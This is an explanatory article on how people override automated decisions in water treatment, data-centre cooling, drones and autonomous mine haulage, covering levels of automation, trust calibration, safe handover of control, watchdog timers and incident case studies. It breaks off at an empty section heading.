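# Human overrides of automated decisions in mines, water treatment and military simulation

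## What is a human override of an automated decision?

A human override occurs when an authorised person rejects, changes or stops an automated decision before or while it takes effect. For example, mine controllers can halt a driverless truck, water treatment operators can replace a chemical dose that software has calculated, and officers in military simulations can reject a course of action that a machine recommends.

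Suppose a drinking-water plant on a river adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or stick in the filters. An AI model calculates the dose from the flow, temperature and turbidity (cloudiness) of the incoming water. One morning the model calculates a dose of 28 milligrams per litre. The operator has just seen brown water at the intake after a night of heavy rain, but the turbidity meter still shows the previous day's low reading. She suspects that mud has fouled the meter, so she enters 40 milligrams per litre and sends a colleague to clean the meter. The plant keeps running with her dose. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) The operator has overridden a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold.

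Requiring prior approval differs from allowing overrides in what happens when the operator does nothing. A water treatment plant that requires approval keeps the old dose until an operator approves the new one, whereas a plant that only allows overrides applies the new dose unless an operator intervenes. Refusing to approve a dose is still an override, because the operator rejects it before it takes effect, but approving doses is not, even if she approves two hundred in a shift.

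An emergency stop differs from an override because it halts the machine, whatever the decision was, without replacing the bad decision. It would be a poor remedy in the dosing case, because stopping the whole plant would interrupt the supply, and stopping only the coagulant pump would send brown water to the filters without coagulant. A later appeal is even less like an override. A householder who complains the following week about cloudy tap water is asking someone to review a decision that has already affected her. She has no authority over the pump and could not have acted in time.

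Override is one part of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The paper summarises the European Union's AI Act as requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to watch for anomalies and interpret outputs, as well as disregard, override or reverse them. Watching and interpreting matter in the dosing case because the operator's authority to type in 40 would have been little use if she had not seen the river.

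### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system's decision takes effect only after a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Plant engineers similarly distinguish advisory mode, in which the system recommends and a person carries out or refuses the recommendation, from closed-loop mode, in which the system sends its decisions straight to the equipment. A person supervising a closed-loop controller is on the loop, and passing control safely from the software to that person is an engineering problem in itself.

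One plant can use several of these arrangements. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about the process industries, gave the example of a plant in which normal operation and shut-down are automatic but operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions manually. An operator there may spend most of a shift watching and then have to take over when the process is behaving strangely.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also used more broadly and loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm and in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, while in machine learning the human's responses also serve as training data. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that people now apply the label to opposite kinds of system. In one of their examples, users can correct a video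 recommender, but the software takes in the correction and still decides what to show. In the other, an AI medical assistant warns a physician that her patient has diabetes and that she should reconsider the oral steroids she has prescribed for a knee injury. She may change the prescription, or answer that the pain is acute and keep it. The physician makes the decision and would still do so without the software, so Natarajan and colleagues propose calling this arrangement "AI in the loop".

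The argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it affects how to evaluate overrides. When the software decides, measuring its accuracy is mostly enough. When a person decides with the software's help, the evaluation should measure the result they reach together, such as the patient's health or the clarity of the treated water, rather than accuracy alone. The dosing model in advisory mode falls into this second category, as does software that assists a physician, because a person makes the decision.

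### Levels of automation

Human factors researchers have long used a numbered scale to describe the many arrangements between full manual control and full automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person could steer directly or leave to a computer for part of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later restated the scale in roughly this form.

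| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
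| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 is the human in the loop in the strict sense. Levels 6 and 7 put the human on the loop.

At level 4 the model displays a dose of 28 milligrams per litre and does nothing else. The operator can enter 40, keep yesterday's dose, or put off the decision until she has done a jar test, in which she stirs different doses into beakers of river water and sees which one clears best. She still controls every part of the decision, including its timing, but the displayed dose may influence her judgement. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, the tendency to agree more readily with a system's answer when one sees it before forming one's own.

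At level 6 the controller displays the same dose and sends it to the pump after, say, ten minutes. The operator can still block or replace the dose before any water gets too little coagulant, but she has to be at the screen and work out within those ten minutes that the meter is wrong. A jar test takes longer than that, so she would have to act on suspicion.

At level 7, the pump is already dosing at 28 grams per cubic metre when the message reaches the operator. She can change the dose only for water that has not yet passed the injection point. If the plant treats 1,200 cubic metres an hour and she takes ten minutes to react, 200 cubic metres move on towards the settling tanks. Each cubic metre has 12 grams too little coagulant, a total shortfall of 2.4 kilograms. This may do no harm, because process plants tend to respond slowly, over minutes or hours, and she may have time to hold back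 or re-treat the affected water. The slow response also means that she will not know for a while whether 40 was the right dose.

From level 8 upwards, the operator may receive no message about a decision, so she may keep her formal authority to override it but never find an occasion to use it. At level 10, she has no means of overriding the system.

A single number for a system's level of automation can hide differences between its functions. Parasuraman and colleagues divided an automated system's work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the water plant, the meter measures turbidity, the model estimates how the water will respond to treatment, the software picks a dose, and the pump delivers it. The operator intervened in the choice of dose, but the fault was in the measurement. If she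 changes only the dose and hands control back, the software will use the same bad reading and pick another low dose. She would do better to mark the meter as faulty too, if the system lets her. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. In this plant, an operator who once judged the water now has to judge the meter and the model.

Others doubt the scale itself. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) criticised the idea of a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. He proposed treating the two as separate dimensions, so that designers could aim for high levels of both. A dosing controller would fit his description if it adjusted the pump every minute, but only within limits set by the operator, who could take manual control at any time. Jamieson and Skraaning went further in a reply to David Kaber,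 a defender of such scales. They called the levels a model "of questionable predictive value" and disputed that they are useful for designing and operating highly automated systems.

These objections are strongest against using the scale to make predictions. A plant manager cannot tell from a rating of 6 how often operators will notice a bad dose within ten minutes. The scale is still useful for describing who may do what, and until when, which is its only purpose in the dosing example.

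### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether the operator uses her authority depends partly on what she thinks of the model. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. They found that writers often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, but they distinguish the two. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. The dosing model is trustworthy if it gives good doses in the conditions for which the plant uses it. Trust is an attitude of the person, an expectation that the system will help her towards her goal when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what she then does with the output, whether she follows, checks or rejects it.

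Any of these can occur without the others. An operator may distrust a sound model, or follow a model she distrusts because her employer has given her no other tool. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. Duenser and Douglas answer that people rely on the technology and also trust, or distrust, those who supply it. They call this the duality of trust. An operator who repeatedly overrides the model's doses may have found a fault in the model, or she may distrust the company that sold it.

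Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, an operator with calibrated trust accepts the model's doses during weeks of steady river flow, when the model has a good record, and checks them closely after a storm. Trusting the system too much leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse.

Automation bias means acting on automated advice, or on the lack of it, when other evidence should have led the person to act differently. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, separates two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice an anomaly when the automation fails. An operator might walk past the brown river without recognising a problem because no alarm has sounded. In an error of commission, she accepts the automated decision without cross-checking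 it or despite contrary information, such as when she confirms a dose of 28 although a jar test points to 40. According to the FAA chapter, early training may reduce errors of commission among people new to automation, but it is less likely to help with errors of omission or with the errors of experts. This guidance comes from aviation research, but it is a reasonable starting assumption for a water company.

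Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject automated advice in favour of human judgement that is no better. Suppose the operator saw the model give one absurd dose and has set every dose by feel since, although according to the plant's records the model's doses would have produced clearer water than hers. The nearest term in the FAA chapter is disuse, which covers ignoring automation or turning it off. Disuse is broader because it includes cases where the person is right to ignore the system.

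An observer who saw only that someone had changed the dose from 28 to 40 could not tell whether this was a good override or algorithm aversion. If the meter had been clean and the river clear, the same change would have been a mistake. The override rate, the share of a system's decisions or recommendations that people reject or change, is therefore a weak measure on its own. A low rate may be due to an excellent model or to nobody checking its output. To find out which, the plant needs an override log, a record of what the system proposed, what the person did instead, why, and what happened next. Even a good log contains little information about the bad doses that people let through.

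### Two purposes of an override

Designers give people an override partly to catch errors. The FAA standard requires automated systems to allow manual control and to preserve safe operation if the automation fails. It also requires that users be able to take over without relying on manual skills that automation may have eroded. Designers also provide overrides to make people willing to use the system. An operator may accept a dosing model more readily if she knows she can overrule it.

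That second effect can occur without any growth in trust. Duenser and Douglas report an argument that people who ask for transparency are asking for more control, which lowers the risk they perceive and so reduces their need to trust. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to overrides, because a person who can take back a decision at any moment risks less by delegating it, whatever she thinks of the software. It would take experiments to find out whether people behave this way.

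The option to override a model can help operators accept it without helping them catch its errors. Operators may welcome a model because they can overrule it, use it every day and, after some months of good doses, stop looking at the river. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this among people who supervise AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence). After approving one request after another, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper mostly covers office and programming work, so it applies to control rooms only by analogy, though Bainbridge had raised a related worry about process plants four decades earlier.

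Operators may also catch every bad dose but spend so much of each shift checking the model that they want to be rid of it. The errors do not reach the water, but sooner or later a supervisor puts the dosing back on manual, and the plant loses the benefit of the model's good doses. The FAA chapter describes the same reaction to warning systems with frequent false alarms, which users come to ignore, mistrust or turn off.

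## How does an override take control safely?

When a supervisor takes a pump away from a dosing model, a person or another program has to start running it, and the plant must avoid any moment when both the model and its replacement are in charge, or neither is. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, defines terms for this exchange. A control point is a part of a system's interface, such as a switch or a software function, where controls can be applied. In a transfer of control, one person or program releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another person or program takes them over (engagement).

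ISO's specification separates transferring control from applying it. If an operator takes over a coagulant pump while it is dosing 28 milligrams per litre, the dose stays at 28 until she enters a new value. The specification sets two conditions for controllability, the property that lets an outside party intervene. The system must present its state well enough for someone to control it, and it must accept and carry out instructions. A plant with mud on its turbidity meter may carry out every instruction correctly and still fail the first condition, because the operator is working from a false reading.

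The ISO vocabulary defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A safe state need not be useful. For example, a driverless truck parked with its brakes on is safe even though it isn't hauling anything. ISO counts uncertain states as unsafe. This strict rule suits handovers, because an operator who cannot tell whether a pump is running should not assume that it is.

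### Forms of override

People can intervene in an automated decision in roughly six ways, which differ in how much of the work they take away from the machine.

| Form | What the person does | What the machine does next | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | Acts only after acceptance; otherwise keeps the previous setting | The person approves out of habit, or the previous setting becomes unsafe during the wait |
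| Veto | Blocks an action before a deadline | Drops the blocked action; without a veto, goes ahead | The deadline passes before the person has understood the problem |
| Modify within limits | Enters a different value | Applies the value if it lies in the permitted range | The range excludes the right value, or the AI soon replaces it |
| Return to advisory mode | Cuts the AI off from the equipment but keeps its recommendations | Displays recommendations and waits | Staff believe the AI is still adjusting the equipment, so nobody does |
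| Take manual control | Operates the equipment directly | Follows the person and ignores the AI | The person is out of practice, or AI commands still get through |
| Stop | Presses a stop button or sends a stop command | Halts, or moves to another safe state | Halting causes harm of its own, or the command never arrives |

Operators use a stop when the other forms of override are too slow. Modifying a value leaves the AI in charge of the next decision. If a dosing model recalculates every five minutes, an operator who changes the dose from 28 to 40 may see it return to 28 at the next calculation. The software therefore needs a rule for whether her value lasts until the next calculation, for a fixed period, or until someone cancels it. The screen also needs to show her which rule applies.

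Designers have to provide for some of these forms early. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers who build or use AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their paper, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, treats the choice of whether users make the final judgement as part of a system's architecture, and mentions AI components that users can disable or switch from a decision mode to a suggestion mode. This option is already common in refineries and chemical plants. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* describes advanced process control, software that adjusts many variables together, and notes that on most sites the operators have the final say and can turn it off. Sometimes they do so because it performs badly after they have made changes without realising the effect.

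### One transfer from start to finish

Suppose the water plant's dosing model runs in closed-loop mode, and the operator wants to move the pump to a fallback controller, a simpler and proven control method. This one multiplies the water flow by a fixed dose and does not use the turbidity meter at all. (The plant and its numbers are again invented.)

The transfer of control begins when an operator or software detects a problem. For example, an operator sees brown water while the model is still dosing for a clear river. Software can detect when a reading leaves its normal range, but that check would miss a meter stuck on a plausible value.

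She then asks for control of the pump, and the plant's control system checks who she is, whether her role covers this pump, and whether a colleague already controls it. These checks protect the plant from intruders and from two operators working against each other. They also take time, so a stop button should work without a password.

The operator's command names the pump, the fallback controller and a dose of 40. Sending "set the dose to 40" is better than "raise the dose by 12" because she can safely send it again if she is unsure whether it arrived. Sending "raise the dose by 12" again would take the dose to 52 if the first command had arrived. The control system also has to cancel the model's pending instructions, which is harder with AI agents that have queued tasks in other software.

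The control system sends back an acknowledgement that it has received and accepted the command. Until that arrives, the screen should keep showing that the model is in control. If the label changed as soon as the operator clicked and the message were lost, she would wrongly believe she had taken control.

At the handover, the control system stops accepting values from the model and starts accepting them from the fallback controller. If the model stops sending commands too early, nothing adjusts the pump, and if it stops too late, both programs send commands and the pump follows whichever arrived last. At a flow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the pump has been delivering 33.6 kilograms of coagulant an hour. The fallback controller takes over at that rate and raises it to 48 kilograms an hour over a minute or two. It would have repeated the model's mistake if it had used the turbidity meter,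 so a fallback controller should share as few sensors as possible with the system it replaces.

The operator needs evidence from the equipment to confirm that the override worked, because a blocked pipe could keep coagulant out of the water even if the command is acknowledged and the pump is running. The operator checks that a flow meter in the coagulant line reads 48 kilograms an hour, and later that the water is clearer. ISO anticipates that a change of state may fail, in which case the system can return to its original state and then either retry or stay there. Here the original state is the bad dose, so a failed handover also needs an alarm.

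The control system records the change in the override log with the time and the operator's name, and the operator adds her reason.

Returning to automatic control deserves as much care as leaving it. After a colleague has cleaned the turbidity meter, the operator can keep the model in advisory mode for an hour and compare its doses with the fallback controller's. If the model now recommends 39, she has some reason to let it control the pump again, but if it still recommends 28, the meter was not the only fault.

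### Setpoint limits, watchdog timers and bumpless transfer

A setpoint limit restricts the values that an automated system or a person may send to the equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes limits for an AI that ran chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at two sites. At one site, the AI could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) and the flow of one group of pumps only between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute.

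In total, the AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can guarantee that it will never send a setpoint of 60, because it can check the number against the limit before sending it. Whether the water stays below 45 degrees also depends on the weather, the building and the accuracy of the software's predictions, so the software can't guarantee that.

Writing the limits down proved hard. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to state every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, which left the AI with no permissible action in certain cycles. Others forbade steps that the old rule-based controller took routinely. Luo and colleagues worked with the building-systems company Trane to remove the conflicts and relax limits that were too tight. Limits on human overrides can also be too tight. If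 the water plant's engineers had capped the dose at 35 to catch typing errors, the operator who needed 40 would have had to find another way around the model.

A watchdog timer deals with software that stops responding. In a typical design, the AI sends a short signal at regular intervals, and each signal resets a countdown on a separate device. If the countdown reaches zero, the device triggers a restart or a switch to the fallback controller. MITRE's *Watchdog Timers* (2019), an entry in an American research organisation's catalogue of defences for industrial control systems, recommends using the timers to detect unresponsive systems quickly and restarting those systems after a timeout. A watchdog cannot detect a bad decision, though, so a dosing model that recommends 28 every five minutes throughout the storm will keep resetting the countdown.

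Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in the output when control changes hands. When a person takes over, the equipment stays at its last setting until they change it. Returning to automatic control is harder because the controller's bias can become outdated while a person runs the equipment by hand. The bias is the part of an ordinary industrial controller's output that accumulates over time, while the other part responds to the present error (the gap between the setpoint and the measurement).

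Take a pump that fills a tank. The operator has been running it by hand at 60 per cent of its speed, and the level is 5 percentage points below the setpoint. The controller multiplies the error by a gain of 2, which contributes 10 per cent. If its bias is still 30 from the day before, switching it on gives an output of 30 + 10 = 40, and the pump abruptly slows although the tank needs water. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, a blog article for the International Society of Automation, gives the standard correction:

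bias = manual output − (gain × error)

Here the bias becomes 60 − (2 × 5) = 50. The controller's first output is then 50 + 10 = 60, the speed the operator had set, and the controller adjusts from there.

Many plants also make the setpoint track the measurement during manual operation, so that the controller starts with no error and holds the current conditions. The teaching page *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* compares this to pressing the set button on a car's cruise control, and adds that the process should be at or near a steady state when the switch happens. McMillan considers bumpless transfer essential for every control loop, but thinks the choice to use setpoint tracking depends on the process. The risk of tracking is that if the operator has left the tank level too low, the controller will keep it too low until someone restores the proper setpoint.

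A smooth transfer can also conflict with the purpose of an override. An operator often takes over because the current output is wrong, and a bumpless transfer keeps that output. Plants can transfer first and then move to the new value at a limited rate, as the fallback controller did with the coagulant. McMillan notes that rate limits reduce the disruption to other equipment and to operators. When harm is seconds away, though, a sudden jump may be necessary.

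### How much time does an override have?

An override prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time + system response time < time until harm

Timing starts when the fault begins, whether or not anyone has seen it. The system's response includes everything between the person's command and the physical result, such as radio delay and braking.

A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres a second. Suppose a remote supervisor needs three seconds to see that something is wrong, four to decide what to do and one to press the button, and the brakes take two more to take effect. In those ten seconds the truck travels about 139 metres. If it then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs another 39 metres to stop. The supervisor can protect a person who is 200 metres ahead when the fault begins, but not one who is 150 metres ahead. A better button would save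 only a fraction of a second, while slowing the truck to 20 kilometres an hour would cut the total stopping distance from 178 metres to about 62. If a hazard is closer than the stopping distance, the truck has to detect it and brake by itself, and mines have separate stop systems for people near the vehicle.

A tank that fills slowly gives the operator more time. If it has room for another 100 cubic metres and is filling 200 cubic metres an hour faster than it drains, it will overflow in half an hour. An operator who sees the alarm after five minutes can spend ten minutes finding the cause and one minute sending a command. If the valve then takes four minutes to close, she has ten minutes to spare. But if she is on her rounds and sees the alarm after 16 minutes, the same steps close the valve at 31 minutes, and the tank overflows. Designers should therefore test the condition against slow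 responses as well as average ones.

A plant may meet the condition for some decisions but not others. In the cooling systems that Luo and colleagues studied, the AI chose new settings every five minutes, and a change in water flow took effect within about that time. But a rule to protect the chillers allowed switching them on or off at most once every two hours. If an AI shut down one chiller too many on a hot afternoon, an operator might have to choose between leaving the building warm and restarting the chiller early, which would add wear.

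When a physical process is slow, a bad control decision takes longer to cause harm but also longer to detect. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, point out that buildings respond slowly to control decisions and that their sensors are noisy and prone to drift. Some damage also builds up gradually, such as the energy wasted by a bad setting. An override can't recover energy that has already been wasted, so it can only limit the total loss.

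### The cooling case

The best-described example of AI control with a human override is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. This system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out and supervise, and asked whether the savings were possible without manual work. Google then let the software control the equipment directly, with operators supervising.

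Every five minutes the software takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the most efficient one that meets its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this cycle. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the chosen action must pass checks in both the cloud and the data centre's local control system before it reaches the equipment. While the AI is in control, the system continuously monitors for constraint breaches and keeps the cloud and the site in constant communication. If the AI breaches a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes, and conventional rules serve as a backup. The eighth mechanism is the human override, which is always available and takes precedence over any AI action.

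The engineers also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than they might have, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Savings still rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. The gap between 40 and 30 per cent is not a reliable measure of the savings given up for safety, because the two figures may use different baselines.

Gamble and Gao developed the system they describe, and their article covers its design more than its performance. They do not report how often operators left AI control, how long a transfer took, or how many automatic failovers occurred. The article is good evidence of what careful engineers thought necessary, but not of how well operators use an override.

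Luo and colleagues ran their AI on a university's chiller plant and on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, Trane's rule-based controller, the Sequence of Operations, controlled the equipment by default. The AI could send recommendations, but they took effect only after the operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI breached a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. DeepMind and Trane could each disable the AI whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

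People could easily turn AI control off, and sometimes it switched off automatically, but a person had to deliberately turn it back on. An automatic return could have switched the plant back and forth between two controllers while the original fault persisted.

The tests lasted three months at each site, with the AI and the rules controlling the plant on alternate days. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex, and kept to most constraints about as well as the rules did. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover from the comparison, so that the effects of one controller would not count for or against the other. The two-hour period was a choice made for the analysis rather than a measured settling time, but it suggests that an operator who judges an override after twenty minutes may still be seeing the effects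 of the previous settings.

Their account also shows how a sound decision can look like a fault. Sensors inside a chiller read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the main sensor for the water supply, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees to deliver water at the permitted maximum of 45. A supervisor who saw only the 47-degree setting might well have overridden it. About 5 per cent of the AI's decisions were experiments, in which it tried promising actions whose results it could not predict confidently. Anyone supervising such a system needs to know which of its actions are experiments.

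Later work has added less evidence than the savings might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work of Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. (Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use.) The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to theirs. This matters little for the override, because the switch, the local checks and the fallback rules sit outside the algorithm and could work whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

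Based on two Austrian projects, Zech and colleagues recommend that the fallback controller also take over, using conservative rules, when sensor data quality drops below a threshold. They report that operators who lose trust in a building's AI often disable it. They offer these as lessons from experience, without a formal empirical method, and extend them to water treatment only by analogy.

### When nothing reacts

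Everything so far assumes that the command arrives. A drone developer among the CSIRO interviewees doubted this in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021). The rules the developer worked under required a human pilot to monitor a drone's automatic target-following mode and be ready to disengage it at any time. The developer asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch and gets no reaction, and observed that "the remote pilot is not always in full control". In the later paper, Sanderson and colleagues give a failed communications link as an example of a cause. One developer's remark is not evidence of how often links fail, but any rule that requires only an attentive person and a switch does not cover such a failure.

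ISO calls this an out-of-control state, meaning an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The causes listed in the specification include interrupted communication, system defects, limited resources and security problems. A drone flying steadily along its planned route can still be in this state if nobody can change its route to avoid a helicopter.

When a drone does not acknowledge a command, the pilot cannot tell whether it never received the command or obeyed it and lost the link before the acknowledgement got through. Sending the command again is sensible if repeating it is harmless, but it does not help while the link is down.

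A drone's response to a lost link has to be on board before the flight. A watchdog timer can count the seconds since the pilot's last message and, when the limit passes, start a response that needs no link. Engineers have to choose that response to suit the machine. A truck can brake to a halt, but a drone that cut its motors would fall, so it might instead hover, land or fly back, depending on its battery and what is below it. Switching the coagulant pump to the fallback controller is better than stopping it, provided the controller runs at the plant, because the plant couldn't reach one in the cloud when the connection was down.

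The length of the countdown is a compromise. A half-second limit would halt a truck at every brief radio dropout, and staff would soon want to lengthen it or switch it off. With a two-second limit, a truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres further before its brakes begin to act, and the time condition should account for that distance. Engineers can check both figures by cutting the link at a closed site and measuring where the truck stops.

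## How are overrides used in mines?

The time available to override an automated decision in a mine varies widely between systems. A driverless haul truck can reach a person within seconds of a wrong decision, so either someone must stop it quickly or it must brake by itself. In a processing plant, which grinds ore and separates the valuable minerals, software recommends settings such as chemical doses, and staff may have hours to accept or reject them.

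Much of the published evidence on haulage comes from Australia, which had 706 of the world's 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022 (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*).

### Who can stop or redirect a haul truck

ISO 17757, an international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, defines autonomous mode as one in which a machine performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without operator interaction. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, quotes this definition with a note that an operator may still give the machine a destination. In practice, a controller in a control room decides where a truck loads and dumps while the truck steers and brakes itself, so the controller is on the loop.

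Trucks may run autonomously only inside an autonomous operating zone, but people also enter the zone to repair roads, spray water, inspect equipment and fix breakdowns. Their vehicles carry a screen that shows each truck's permission line, the stretch of road it is about to use. The system also draws a safety boundary around each person's vehicle, and a truck brakes if the boundary crosses its path.

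| Who or what intervenes | What they can do | Typical trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Stop, slow or reroute trucks | A radio call, an alarm, rain | Cannot see the road surface and has many trucks to watch |
| Person in a manned vehicle | Lock an area against trucks; at some mines, press a stop control | Work in the trucks' path, or a machine coming too close | May forget the lock or notice the machine too late |
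| Person on foot | Press a portable stop device, if the mine issues one | A machine moving unexpectedly | May have only a second or two |
| The truck | Brake | An obstacle, a crossed boundary, a departure from its lane, a lost radio link | May slide on a wet road |

Mines depend on the truck to brake by itself when a hazard is too close for anyone to react. This is not a human override, because no person decides to brake.

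One controller told a researcher that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one colleague planning all the work for them. Controllers depend on people in the pit for information about the road. In underground work at the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that one person could control four semi-autonomous loaders, but crews settled on three because controlling four was too tiring. Some crews gave each operator three fixed machines, and others let any of the three operators on shift take over any loader.

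Workers in the pit can call the controller to stop an automated machine, which can work well when the machine is slow. In May 2018, an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were drilling manually, after someone entered the wrong boundary in the control system. Workers saw the rig behind a manned drill and called the controller, who stopped it about 15 metres away. Nobody was hurt. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 15 metres in less than a second and a half.

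Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), says mines should have emergency procedures for isolating all or part of an autonomous area and for shutting down the machines. If part of the system fails, the whole system should shut down to a safe condition. Mines must report any moving machine that fails to stop on a command from the control room or its own on-board system, but not a machine that fails to start. The code does not cover remote operations centres, although companies are increasingly moving their controllers into them.

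Regulators do not treat the control room operator as the main defence against collisions. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet on collisions involving autonomous equipment, lists five critical controls: the design of roads and work areas, separation of people from machines, proximity detection with collision avoidance, fit-for-purpose autonomous systems, and isolation of a machine's energy sources. A stop command from the control room is not listed separately, though a fit-for-purpose system would presumably accept one.

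### What goes wrong on the haul road

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks that mines reported to the Western Australian regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 incidents, a manned vehicle crossed into a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost traction on wet roads.

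These figures are counts of reported problems, not rates, and they would not include a controller who slowed the trucks before a storm. Automation seems to have made haulage safer. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over a four-year period during which driverless trucks were introduced. This compares a single mine before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed, but Rio Tinto has reported a similarly large difference in near misses between its autonomous and manual sites.

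Loss of traction leaves almost no time for an override. In July 2017 an unloaded truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels slipped. It braked, slid out of its lane, braked harder and stopped against a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of the road. This took nine seconds, with four between the hard braking and the stop. An early investigation suggested that someone had overwatered the ramp. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is always the best response to a slide, but no controller could have diagnosed this one and chosen a better response in the time available.

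In March 2019, in heavy rain, an empty truck lost traction, left its lane and hit a loaded truck. Both were driverless, so nobody was at risk. The useful override in such a case is an earlier one, such as lowering the speed limit as soon as the road is wet. This depends on someone in the pit telling the controller about the water. That year, the Australian transport news site Fully Loaded reported comments from the Western Australian regulator, which stressed that controllers must make sound decisions and that verifying local conditions was critical.

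Overrides can also cause errors. At one mine, when a truck's dumping assignment failed, controllers had to tip its load remotely. They had to check the traffic lights at the tipping point first, but some loads still went in on a red light. At the same mine, trucks drove into areas where people were working because the drivers of light vehicles had forgotten to lock those areas.

### A water cart in the truck's path

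In August 2014, during a night shift at an open pit in Western Australia, a controller directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck would turn and recognised its path too late to avoid it. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not prevent the collision. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the cart driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

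A controller would have needed far more warning than was available to stop the truck remotely. With the ten-second delay and braking rate assumed earlier for a remote supervisor, a truck at 40 kilometres an hour would travel about 111 metres before it began to slow and another 25 before it stopped. The controller would have had to see the conflict at least 136 metres ahead, but the control-room screen showed the turn as a valid route.

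The best chance to override the system came before the truck set off, when the controller, or whoever released the loop for use, could have held the loop back until the mine had marked the intersection and told drivers about it. WorkSafe WA listed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system among the causes. The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, published the year after the collision, lists the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks for mines to assess.

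### A stop control that came after the collision

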